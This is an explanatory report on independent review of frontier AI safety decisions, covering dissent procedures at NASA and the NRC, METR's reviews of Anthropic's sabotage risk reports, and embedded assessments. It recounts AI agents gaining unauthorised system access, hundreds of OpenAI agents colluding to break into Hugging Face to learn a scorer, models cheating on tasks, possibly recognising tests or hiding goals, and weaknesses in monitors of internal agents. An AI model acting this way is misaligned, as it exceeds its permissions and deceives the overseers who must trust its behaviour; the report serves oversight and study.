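| External audit | 75% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Risk committee of the board | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less |

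OpenAI has the most clearly defined review committees. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse decisions. But OpenAI's leaders can also decide without the advisory group, so they could approve an urgent launch that the group hasn't reviewed.

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant training and launch decisions and oversees compliance with the company's framework. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer is responsible for managing the risk or for challenging those who manage it. Someone who approves a launch is poorly placed to criticise it afterwards. Anthropic also sends its reports to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board with power to elect some of the directors. Anthropic's framework promised that outsiders would review about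 once a year whether staff had followed the procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that helped govern it. The next version replaced the names with "appropriate governance function". The same councils may still meet, but an outsider can no longer ask whether a specific council approved a specific model. Microsoft scored highest of the twelve on internal audit, with 50%, because its framework falls under the company's existing audit arrangements. It isn't clear whether those auditors examine AI risks or only paperwork.

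The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. Doing more is plausible for large firms with long-established audit departments. The promises also change. While Stelling and colleagues were finishing their study, Anthropic released version 3 of its framework, which dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not, and published a long explanation. The scores describe the earlier text, so they need to be checked against the current framework before anyone relies on them.

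### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, after foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The accident investigation board concluded that the managers responsible for schedule and cost also had too much control over technical requirements. It recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for schedule or cost.

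NASA set up an independent technical authority under its chief engineer and later reorganised it, so that engineering, safety and medical specialists each had a chain of command separate from the project managers'. It also created a procedure for dissenting opinions, under which someone who disagrees with a decision can ask to have the objection recorded and sent to a higher level. Managers and technical specialists at that level consider it together, and the dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator.

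In June 2006, under the new structure, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* until engineers had fixed another foam problem on the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* returned safely in July.

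One safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right, but he heard the objection directly from senior people who had no schedule to meet, and everyone knew who had taken the risk and why. An AI company could aim for the same, although few AI model launches have a fallback comparable to the space station.

It is harder to judge how well the procedure works in less prominent cases. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), written for the US nuclear regulator, compared several organisations' dissent procedures. NASA had an ombudsman and accepted anonymous dissent, but it measured the procedure's performance only through questions in its safety-culture surveys.

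### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, gives its own staff a formal way to dispute the agency's positions. Under the directive that the NRC (2023) issued, a differing professional opinion goes through these steps:

1. The employee discusses the disagreement with a supervisor. The agency expects this to settle most cases.
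2. If it doesn't, the employee submits the opinion in writing. The enforcement office assigns it to a senior manager, who will decide.
3. The enforcement office, the senior manager and the employee together set up a panel of staff who know the subject.
4. The panel reports, and the senior manager gives the employee a decision with reasons. The agency's goal is to finish within 135 business days.
5. The employee can appeal to the agency's executive director or to the commissioners. The goal for an appeal is 77 business days.

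The directive forbids reprisals by managers or colleagues. Contractors can use the procedure too, and can ask for extra pay for the time they spend writing the opinion.

Few people use the procedure. The NRC (2014) counted 28 opinions filed since 2004, or two to three a year. Of these, 24 had led to decisions and one had been withdrawn. In an agency-wide survey, 15% of employees said they would be unwilling to use the procedure. The NRC found that figure encouraging but noted that very few of its staff had direct experience of filing.

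*Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, a 2000 audit by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general, found a strong perception among staff that filing a dissent would harm their careers. It also found cases that had stayed open for years. *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (Government Executive, 2014) cites an agency report acknowledging that this perception can deter people from filing even if no one retaliates.

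A later study of reprisals, by Renee Pedersen, became public in 2018. Pedersen had once managed the dissent programmes, Utility Dive reported. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, took the study as proof of a "chilled work environment", but part of the evidence is thin. In *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, the group estimates that fewer than a dozen people a year file dissenting opinions, and answering the surveys of filers was voluntary. The surveys can show that some dissenters felt punished, but not how often managers punish dissent.

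Harrison's review collected more than 400 concerns about the NRC's procedures. The agency's records supported the complaints about delay but had no data on the other concerns. Harrison also warned against judging such a procedure by the number of cases, which can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Two or three filings a year may mean that supervisors settle most disagreements, or that staff have given up. Harrison recommended an ombudsman and more openness about outcomes, partly because the US drug regulator's survey results had improved after it made differing opinions more visible.

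Since then, the NRC has been under pressure to handle cases faster. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (October 2025) recommended that the agency keep matching its effort on each case to the safety significance of the issue. In March 2026 the NRC revised its programme to cut the time each case takes, as part of a wider drive for faster licensing, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Faster answers would address one of the dissenters' oldest complaints, provided the panels still have time to investigate.

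A procedure that takes 135 business days, or about six months, is far too slow for an AI company with a launch eight weeks away. The NRC's "non-concurrence" process is a better model for a pending launch. It lets someone who helped write or review a draft formally object before the agency adopts it. The slower procedure suits disputes about settled policy, such as whether the company's test for cyberattack skills measures the right thing.

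### "Effective challenge" in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much money to hold in reserve, and a faulty model can cost a great deal. In 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance on the problem, known as SR 11-7, and other regulators adopted it. Its central idea, which NIST later borrowed for AI, was "effective challenge". FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), the bank-deposit insurer's version, lists what this takes:

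- incentives, which are stronger when the critics are separate from the developers and the bank's pay practices support criticism
- competence, meaning enough technical skill to analyse the model
- influence, which comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers

The FDIC also explains that a model's users make poor critics because they notice what affects their own results or pay and seldom question an error in their favour. A sales team's satisfaction with a new AI model is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

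On 17 April 2026 US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps "effective challenge" and still calls for reviewers with expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. But its definition of effective challenge no longer mentions pay, and the regulators now write that the quality of a model's validation depends on the rigour of the work rather than on the organisational structure. Internal audit's role is to judge whether the bank's checks are rigorous without repeating them.

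The regulators now state that a bank will face no supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI and AI agents because they considered them too new and fast-changing. A frontier developer can therefore borrow the idea of effective challenge from banking, but no current US model-risk guidance applies that idea to systems like its own.

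Some evidence suggests that strong risk officers make banks safer. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored US bank holding companies on how powerful and independent their risk management was, using details such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it.

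This doesn't prove that the risk officers were the cause. A cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the bank would have done better than other banks even with a weaker officer. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to control for this statistically, but nobody assigned risk officers to banks at random. Banks can also learn what a bad risk looks like from decades of loan losses, while AI companies have no such record for the worst harms they worry about.

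### Signs that independence is only nominal

A reviewer can report to the board on the organisation chart while executives control everything that matters to the reviewer. The following signs of whether a reviewer is independent are easier to find in a company's records than in its published policies.

- The executive under review sets the reviewer's pay, or can veto a promotion.
- The scope shrinks between the first draft and the final assignment. A review of whether a launch is safe becomes a review of whether staff followed the procedure, and nobody has recorded who made the change.
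- Findings reach the board only in a summary that management wrote or edited. Directors should be able to get the full report and to meet the head of audit without executives in the room.
- Reviewers check controls that they helped to design, with no waiting period.
- Reviewers receive policies and presentations but no incident records, and a manager sits in on their interviews.
- Executives may decide without the review, and have done so more than once without writing down why.
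- Nobody can name a launch that the reviewers delayed or changed. That proves little after one or two launches, but it is a bad sign after ten.

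## Reviewing a written case that a model is safe enough

Even an independent reviewer needs definite claims to challenge. Slides and verbal assurances seldom provide them, so some frontier developers now write risk reports, which set out how much danger a model poses and the evidence for that view. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a pilot report with one internal and one external review. The reviewers described their work in unusual detail, and later reviews of Anthropic's reports show how well the method works as models become more capable.

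### The claim about Claude Opus 4

The pilot was a practice run. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic's safety framework would require a written case of this kind once a model passed a certain capability threshold, which Opus 4 had not. People were already using Opus 4, so no launch depended on the outcome, and the reviewers were under less pressure than if an objection could have delayed a product.

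Anthropic (2025) judged the sabotage risk from Opus 4 to be "very low, but not completely negligible". Sabotage risk here means the risk that the model acts harmfully on its own and so contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The concern is that the model might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. The claim did not cover deliberate misuse by people or everyday faults such as flattery. Anthropic gave no probability because its writers did not understand the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on one.

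Three statements about the model carried much of the argument:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of work on its own.
- On complex tasks it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

The writers then examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. For each, they judged how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, and Anthropic's ability to notice and respond. They also asked whether the model could have fooled them about any of the three statements. In one experiment, Opus 4 had to carry out a harmful side task without getting caught. When it could reason in writing first, it always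 mentioned the side task. The writers admitted that better prompting might have produced a more competent saboteur.

### Two reviews and a corrected answer

Anthropic finished its main draft on 20 August 2025 and sent it out for review. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed it for the Alignment Stress-Testing team, an internal group that challenges the company's safety work. They could read every passage Anthropic meant to withhold from the public. Bowman and colleagues report that the internal reviewers endorsed the risk assessment but doubted some of the argument and evidence.

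The outside reviewer was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR lists what it saw in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025):

- the full report, including the passages that Anthropic planned to redact
- a draft of the internal review
- sample data from tests of the model's alignment
- the evidence that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold
- answers to its questions, some in writing and some in calls with staff

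Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model. METR read the internal reviewers' draft soon after starting its own review. Reading it probably saved time, but the agreement between the two reviews is slightly weaker evidence than if the reviewers had worked separately.

METR's most productive step was to list ten assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on and ask Anthropic to confirm or deny each with a short explanation. One assumption concerned the reasoning that Opus 4 writes out before it answers, which Anthropic partly relies on for monitoring. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out while still acting on them.

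Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and said it had moved away from such training in newer models. The review was useful without catching Anthropic in a lie, because METR's specific question led the company to check a belief its staff had taken for granted.

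METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the completed checklist, to check whether they would give the same answers as their employer. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal chat system. By publication, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. Interviewing staff this way is a good method, but one person is a very small sample.

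### What METR accepted and disputed

METR agreed that the sabotage risk from Opus 4 was very low. It agreed outright that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, but only "mostly" that it could not hide its reasoning and had no stable dangerous goals. It graded each objection as minor, significant or critical. A significant objection creates real uncertainty about part of the argument, while a critical one is serious enough to threaten the conclusion. METR found nothing critical, but three significant objections remained in the published review:

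- **Unwritten intentions.** Anthropic argued that a scheming model would have to plan in its written reasoning, where someone would notice. METR replied that hiding a bad goal might come to a model as a habit that needs no written planning, especially after training that discouraged it from writing such things down.
- **Recognisable tests.** Opus 4 might have learned to tell a test from real use without writing that down either, in which case good behaviour in tests would show less than Anthropic thought.
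- **Missing steps.** Anthropic had not explained how it decided that certain kinds of sabotage were too complex for the model. Some might be quite easy at a company that took no precautions.

METR also had some minor objections. Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 as a sign of its limited abilities, but METR thought this showed almost nothing about whether the model could complete a complex task. METR also disagreed that a misaligned model would have little to gain by appearing weaker than it was, because such a model might want to mislead researchers about the trend in capabilities while it waited for a better opportunity.

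An earlier version of METR's review contained 17 minor and 6 significant objections. The final version contained 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. Anthropic finalised its report on 26 October and published it with both reviews two days later. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they did not accept every concern and that more time might have settled some disagreements, but they preferred to publish rather than wait for consensus. Publishing at that point made the documents more useful, because readers could see which objections remained after ten weeks of argument.

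### Faster reviews of Opus 4.6

METR reviewed Anthropic's next sabotage risk report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in about three weeks. It received the report on 11 February 2026, asked more than two dozen questions and sent Anthropic its draft review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. The next day, METR submitted reviews of both versions for Anthropic's approval. METR advised readers to use its review of the February version, because that review assessed the report as Anthropic had first presented it.

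METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though METR objected more strongly to the argument this time. It thought Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's tests as artificial. It also thought the tests could be missing some kinds of bad behaviour, because several kinds had already been seen, including cheating on METR's own tasks. METR also saw little evidence for any upper limit on what the model could do without supervision.

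Anthropic based its view of that limit mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three had said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR pointed out that the follow-up may also have put pressure on them. As far as METR's account shows, Anthropic followed up only with these five, whose answers counted against its view. A fair follow-up would have questioned some of the other eleven too.

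METR dropped two significant and six minor objections in response to Anthropic's revised report. METR's second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) changed the verdict on Anthropic's claim about training incentives from "mostly agree" to "agree", but left the verdict on whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals from the tests at "uncertain". Rewording a report can remove an objection without making the model safer, which is a good reason to keep both versions.

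METR also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer advising before a launch has no such evidence, so an AI company that used METR's method for a launch decision should expect less certain verdicts from the same amount of work.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

As models improved, METR began to find Anthropic's arguments less adequate. In May 2026 it published *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development. Anthropic rated that risk very low, but METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the rating, which again rested largely on the survey of 16 staff.

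Anthropic's next full report, published in August, ran to 186 pages. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a more explicit structure than the pilot, with eight numbered claims, a list of limitations and a review by Claude. Claude may well have found real mistakes, but an AI model is a poor choice to judge an argument about whether models like it are hiding something.

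METR's review of the misalignment section appeared on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that its July models posed a low risk, but mainly because of the limits of what those models could do, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

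A company could quote only the first half of that verdict and truthfully say that an outside reviewer had agreed with it. The second half matters more for the future, because it bases the reassurance on the model's limited ability, and developers are working hard to make models more capable.

A model's abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Before Claude Mythos 5 launched in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor decisions in an open-ended research task. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were getting harder to measure. A case that rests on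 what a model can't do may therefore stop being true without anyone noticing at the time.

### What readers can't see

A reviewer who has read the full report can tell everyone else whether the parts cut from the public version matter. For the pilot, METR looked at how much Anthropic had cut, whether its stated reasons were fair, whether the cuts were reasonably balanced against the public interest, and whether any of the cut text affected METR's disagreements. Most of the cuts concerned how Anthropic trains its models and filters their data. METR found the cuts small and reasonable, but it asked for a public summary of the withheld evidence on how much more advanced Opus 4 was than an earlier model, because part of the argument depended on that evidence. Anthropic added some information in response.

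METR checked five redacted passages in the Opus 4.6 report. It found that one passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, though the material was commercially sensitive. It also thought that Anthropic could have revealed part of one passage with little downside. But METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published what it told METR privately. A check of redactions can miss evidence that a company never put in its report.

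METR partly made up for this by marking the objections it had dropped because of private evidence, so readers knew about those objections even if they couldn't see the evidence that answered them.

Withheld evidence mattered much more later in 2026. In October, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In November, METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on much greater access. The assessment disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so that it wouldn't help other AI developers.

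Anthropic had good commercial reasons for this and possibly good safety reasons too. But the evidence that best shows how fast AI is speeding up research is also valuable to competitors, so this problem will probably get worse. METR could at least state its main conclusions freely and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where they have to rely on METR's judgement, and a company should allow at least this much disclosure.

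### Criticising an argument and estimating the risk

In most of these reviews, METR started from something Anthropic had written. The reviewer asks whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and the company has to answer. This kind of review is good at exposing vague claims, weak inferences and unchecked assumptions, as the corrected answer about training pressure shows. It is much worse at finding what the company left out or never knew.

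In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Neither Anthropic's February report nor METR's reviews could take this into account, because nobody had found it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents but left out some that should have been included. Staff discovered the January incident in August, when they came across the missing transcripts while gathering material for METR.

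The incident might not have changed anyone's view that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it belonged among the examples of bad behaviour that METR discussed in February. In 2025, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into finding and recording incidents, so that finding none would be stronger evidence. Reading the February report closely could not have replaced that search.

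To make an independent estimate, a reviewer decides which routes to harm matter, collects evidence on each and reaches its own figure or rating, instead of starting from the developer's text. METR tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set themselves running without permission. In a June progress report, METR (2026) lists the kinds of evidence it used to assess the agents' abilities, including public information about real-world performance and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. METR also rated real incidents by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it had been.

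An independent estimate can reveal a danger that a developer's report omits, and it allows comparison between companies. METR now considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than reviews of one model at release. But an independent estimate takes more time and access, the reviewer can also make mistakes, and the developer doesn't have to defend its reasoning line by line.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field needs new evidence more than it needs checks on companies' claims. Most of those claims are too vague to verify, and no company has published a set that covers all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra works at METR, which produces this kind of evidence, so the argument favours Cotra's employer. But Cotra also makes METR's job harder by adding the condition that evaluators should publish enough of their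 evidence for other scientists to judge the quality of their work.

Vague claims are a reason to make developers write better ones as well as to investigate independently. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) combined the two methods. With extensive access to internal data, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reviewer with only Anthropic's report would have struggled to reach the second conclusion.

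### A procedure for attacking a written case

Most companies can't commission a months-long outside assessment for every launch, but any company reviewing its own written case can do better than circulate it for comments. The steps below draw on what worked in METR's reviews and what METR found missing. They assume the company is eight weeks from launching the coding agent described in earlier sections.

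1. **Fix the claim.** Name the version of the model, its users, its safeguards, the harm and the period. "The agent is safe enough" can't fail a review. "In its first six months with business customers, fewer than one session in 10,000 will destroy data that the customer wanted to keep" can. Save this version of the document before anyone reviews it, so that later changes are visible.

2. **List the assumptions that carry it.** For each piece of evidence, ask whether the conclusion would still stand without it. METR complained that Anthropic often left this unclear. Start the list afresh each time, because assumptions get lost. The pilot report depended partly on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale, and METR noticed that this condition had disappeared from the Opus 4.6 report. Old assurances expire too. Among the problems disclosed in the August 2026 report, Zvi Mowshowitz's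 *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists considerable grading pressure on models' written reasoning, the practice Anthropic had said it was moving away from a year earlier.

3. **Assign an attacker to each assumption.** The attacker should not have produced the evidence and should be able to see the raw data. Someone who already doubts the assumption is the best choice. Ask a few knowledgeable employees the same questions before they have seen the official answers, and interview more than one. Give one more person the job of looking for dangers that the list omits.

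4. **Write down what would change the conclusion.** Do this before the results arrive, and keep everyone's original answers. If someone questions the people who gave worrying answers, they should question some of the others in the same way.

5. **Answer every objection in writing.** The authors either change the case, run a test or explain why they disagree. The attacker then records whether the reply settled the matter. If private evidence settled it, the record should mention that.

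For the coding agent, part of the list might look like this:

| Assumption | Attacker | What would change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent almost never deletes files without permission | An engineer from another team | Any such deletion in 30,000 realistic trials |
| It behaves the same in tests as in real use | A researcher who did not design the tests | A clearly higher failure rate in early customers' logs |
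| Staff can stop a harmful session in time | A security specialist who stages incidents | Staff miss more than one staged incident in twenty |
| Customers understand what access they are granting | Someone who handles complaints | Most customers in a trial can't say what the agent may delete |
| The list covers every serious danger | An experienced outsider | A plausible route to serious harm that nobody has examined |

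The figure of 30,000 comes from a rule of thumb in statistics. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. The result applies only if the trials resemble real use, so someone needs to be assigned specifically to challenge that assumption. Calculations like this often show that a company has claimed more than it could have tested.

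At the end, reviewers should state separately whether they believe the conclusion and whether the written case supports it. In its October review, METR judged that the conclusion was probably right but that the written case did not support it. A single overall grade would have hidden that difference. Reviewers should also consider the objections together, because several significant problems can undermine a conclusion even if none would alone.

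The company should then publish the case, the reviews and the replies, including any unresolved disagreements. It may have to redact trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but it should not be able to redact a reviewer's verdict. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the Opus 4.6 reviews and the October 2026 review. It did not use the veto, and METR disclosed that the veto existed. Still, readers can't tell how many unfavourable reviews a company with such a veto has blocked, so reviewers and the company should agree before a review starts that the company may remove only specified kinds of confidential information.

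## Giving outside reviewers access and authority

METR could critique the written case Anthropic gave it, but it couldn't see incidents that Anthropic had missed. Outsiders can find such incidents only by examining a company's systems themselves. In an embedded assessment, they do this from inside the company, with much the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as an employee has.

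Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the finished model isn't enough. Some of the most serious risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and many of them depend as much on the company's controls as on the model. Apollo's business is testing models and it is preparing to do embedded work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the events of 2026 support the paper's argument.

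### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1:** Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly draw conclusions about one system. This matched the best practice of early 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI.
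- **AAL-2:** Auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3:** Auditors take much less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks.
- **AAL-4:** Auditors can also rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

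Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels. METR's reviews of Anthropic's written reports probably belong at AAL-1, and an embedded assessment comes closer to AAL-2. Even an embedded reviewer has to trust that the company isn't hiding something.

### The first two embedded assessments

In March 2026 David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents for misbehaviour. METR (2026) reports that Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses, one of which Anthropic fixed within a day. None of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6.

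Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but to miss others. Much of his confidence rested on the agents knowing little about the monitoring. In one test, agents had to tell good ideas for subverting Anthropic's controls from bad ones. The best agent scored 59%, where guessing would give 50%, and a human specialist scored about 90% on a sample of the questions. The agents' low score was reassuring in March 2026, but this reassurance will end once models get better at the task.

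The second assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so a review tied to product launches would not have covered it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first bad behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

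OpenAI let in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. After reading the agents' messages and reasoning, the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked. The Decoder had earlier reported that the aim was to steal the test answers.

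| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | One from METR | Two from METR, one from Redwood Research |
| Time | Three weeks | Six days over three visits, after a plan for two days |
| Subject | Part of the monitoring and security around internal agents | Seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why |
| Left out | Apparently, whether staff act on the monitors' warnings in time | OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, its own investigation and planned repairs, and a later break-in at OpenAI itself |
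| Access missing | METR reported no refusals | Use of the main model; direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Published | A short account in March, more detail in May | A 91-page report in August |

OpenAI had shut down and locked away the main model, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could ask for more data, which OpenAI gave generously. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it supplied 1,196, picked by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR estimated that the final collection captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

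Three people could not read all that in six days, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. METR found errors in the agents' work, expected there were more, and could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled it.

On the same day, OpenAI published its own 37-page report, which Fortune (2026) describes as the full account of events before and after the attack. METR had not seen the report in advance and did not check its claims. On questions outside METR's scope, readers have to rely on OpenAI and its advisers, such as the security firm CrowdStrike.

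### What reviewers may examine

A developer and its reviewers should settle the terms before work begins. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, go through the options, concentrating on the AI that developers use in-house. They want every embedded assessment to cover at least three areas:

- **Monitoring:** would the company notice harmful behaviour by its own agents, and would someone act on the warning in time?
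- **Security controls and permissions:** what can the agents reach, and can they get round the restrictions?
- **Alignment:** does a model pick up bad tendencies during training or use, and will today's methods of preventing that work on stronger models?

A review with a narrow scope is easier to agree on and finish, but it may miss a fault just outside that scope. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of the traffic in one category of internal activity, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. A reviewer asked only to check that figure might well have confirmed it without finding this gap.

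Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine the whole company and four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. How the company makes and records its safety decisions is the most relevant subject for someone reviewing a launch, but Charnock and colleagues leave it to an appendix. Reviewers of the coding agent from earlier sections would want to sit in on the launch meeting as well as test the agent.

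### How reviewers get information

Reviewers can test systems, question staff and read records. Charnock and colleagues recommend all three, because each makes it possible to check the others.

Testing live systems shows how safeguards work in practice and reveals faults that appear only when two systems interact. It can also set off false alarms or disrupt real work, though the company can label the reviewers' activity so staff recognise it.

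By interviewing staff, reviewers can learn things that nobody has written down and compare what they hear with the official account. The investigators at OpenAI spoke with nine researchers in some depth, compared with one employee in METR's 2025 review of Anthropic. But people may censor themselves when an outsider is present, or move the conversation to a channel the outsider can't see.

Reviewers can check the company's claims against its incident logs, transcripts and board minutes. Lawyers need time to prepare these records, and a court may later demand them.

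An earlier paper by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) notes that outside evaluators often get limited use of the model, little information and little time. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. The later paper offers a more usable standard, which is that reviewers should see what the company's own staff see when doing similar work. The company should also grant further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse. If it refuses, it should tell the reviewers why, and they can report the refusal.

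### How long they stay

A fixed-length visit is easy to plan, but it may end before the reviewers understand what they have found. The investigators' two days at OpenAI became six only because the company invited them back. A flexible visit continues until the reviewers have answered the agreed questions, which suits the work better but makes the cost hard to predict.

If the developer decides when to invite reviewers, it may choose moments when it expects a good result. A fixed timetable removes that choice but gives staff time to fix or hide problems beforehand. Reviews triggered by an incident depend on the developer noticing the incident and reporting it, and OpenAI took at least a week to notice this one. British food hygiene inspectors and international nuclear inspectors routinely make unannounced visits, but these are harder to arrange at an AI company, where a visitor needs vetting,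 a company laptop and an escort.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that reviewers should be on site all the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents. The US nuclear regulator already stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and federal bank examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks. Residents can follow a repair through to the end and start on a new problem without negotiating a new contract. Eight weeks before the coding agent's launch, a resident team would already know the systems, while a team invited at that point might spend its first few weeks on contracts and passes.

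Residents may also grow too friendly with the people they review. Charnock et al. suggest that the residents' colleagues who don't work at the developer check the findings from time to time.

### Who selects and pays them

So far, reviewers have needed the developer's agreement, so a developer can turn away a critic it dislikes. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Letting the inspected party object to a particular person is less worrying. Even in international nuclear inspections, states can object to individual inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets.

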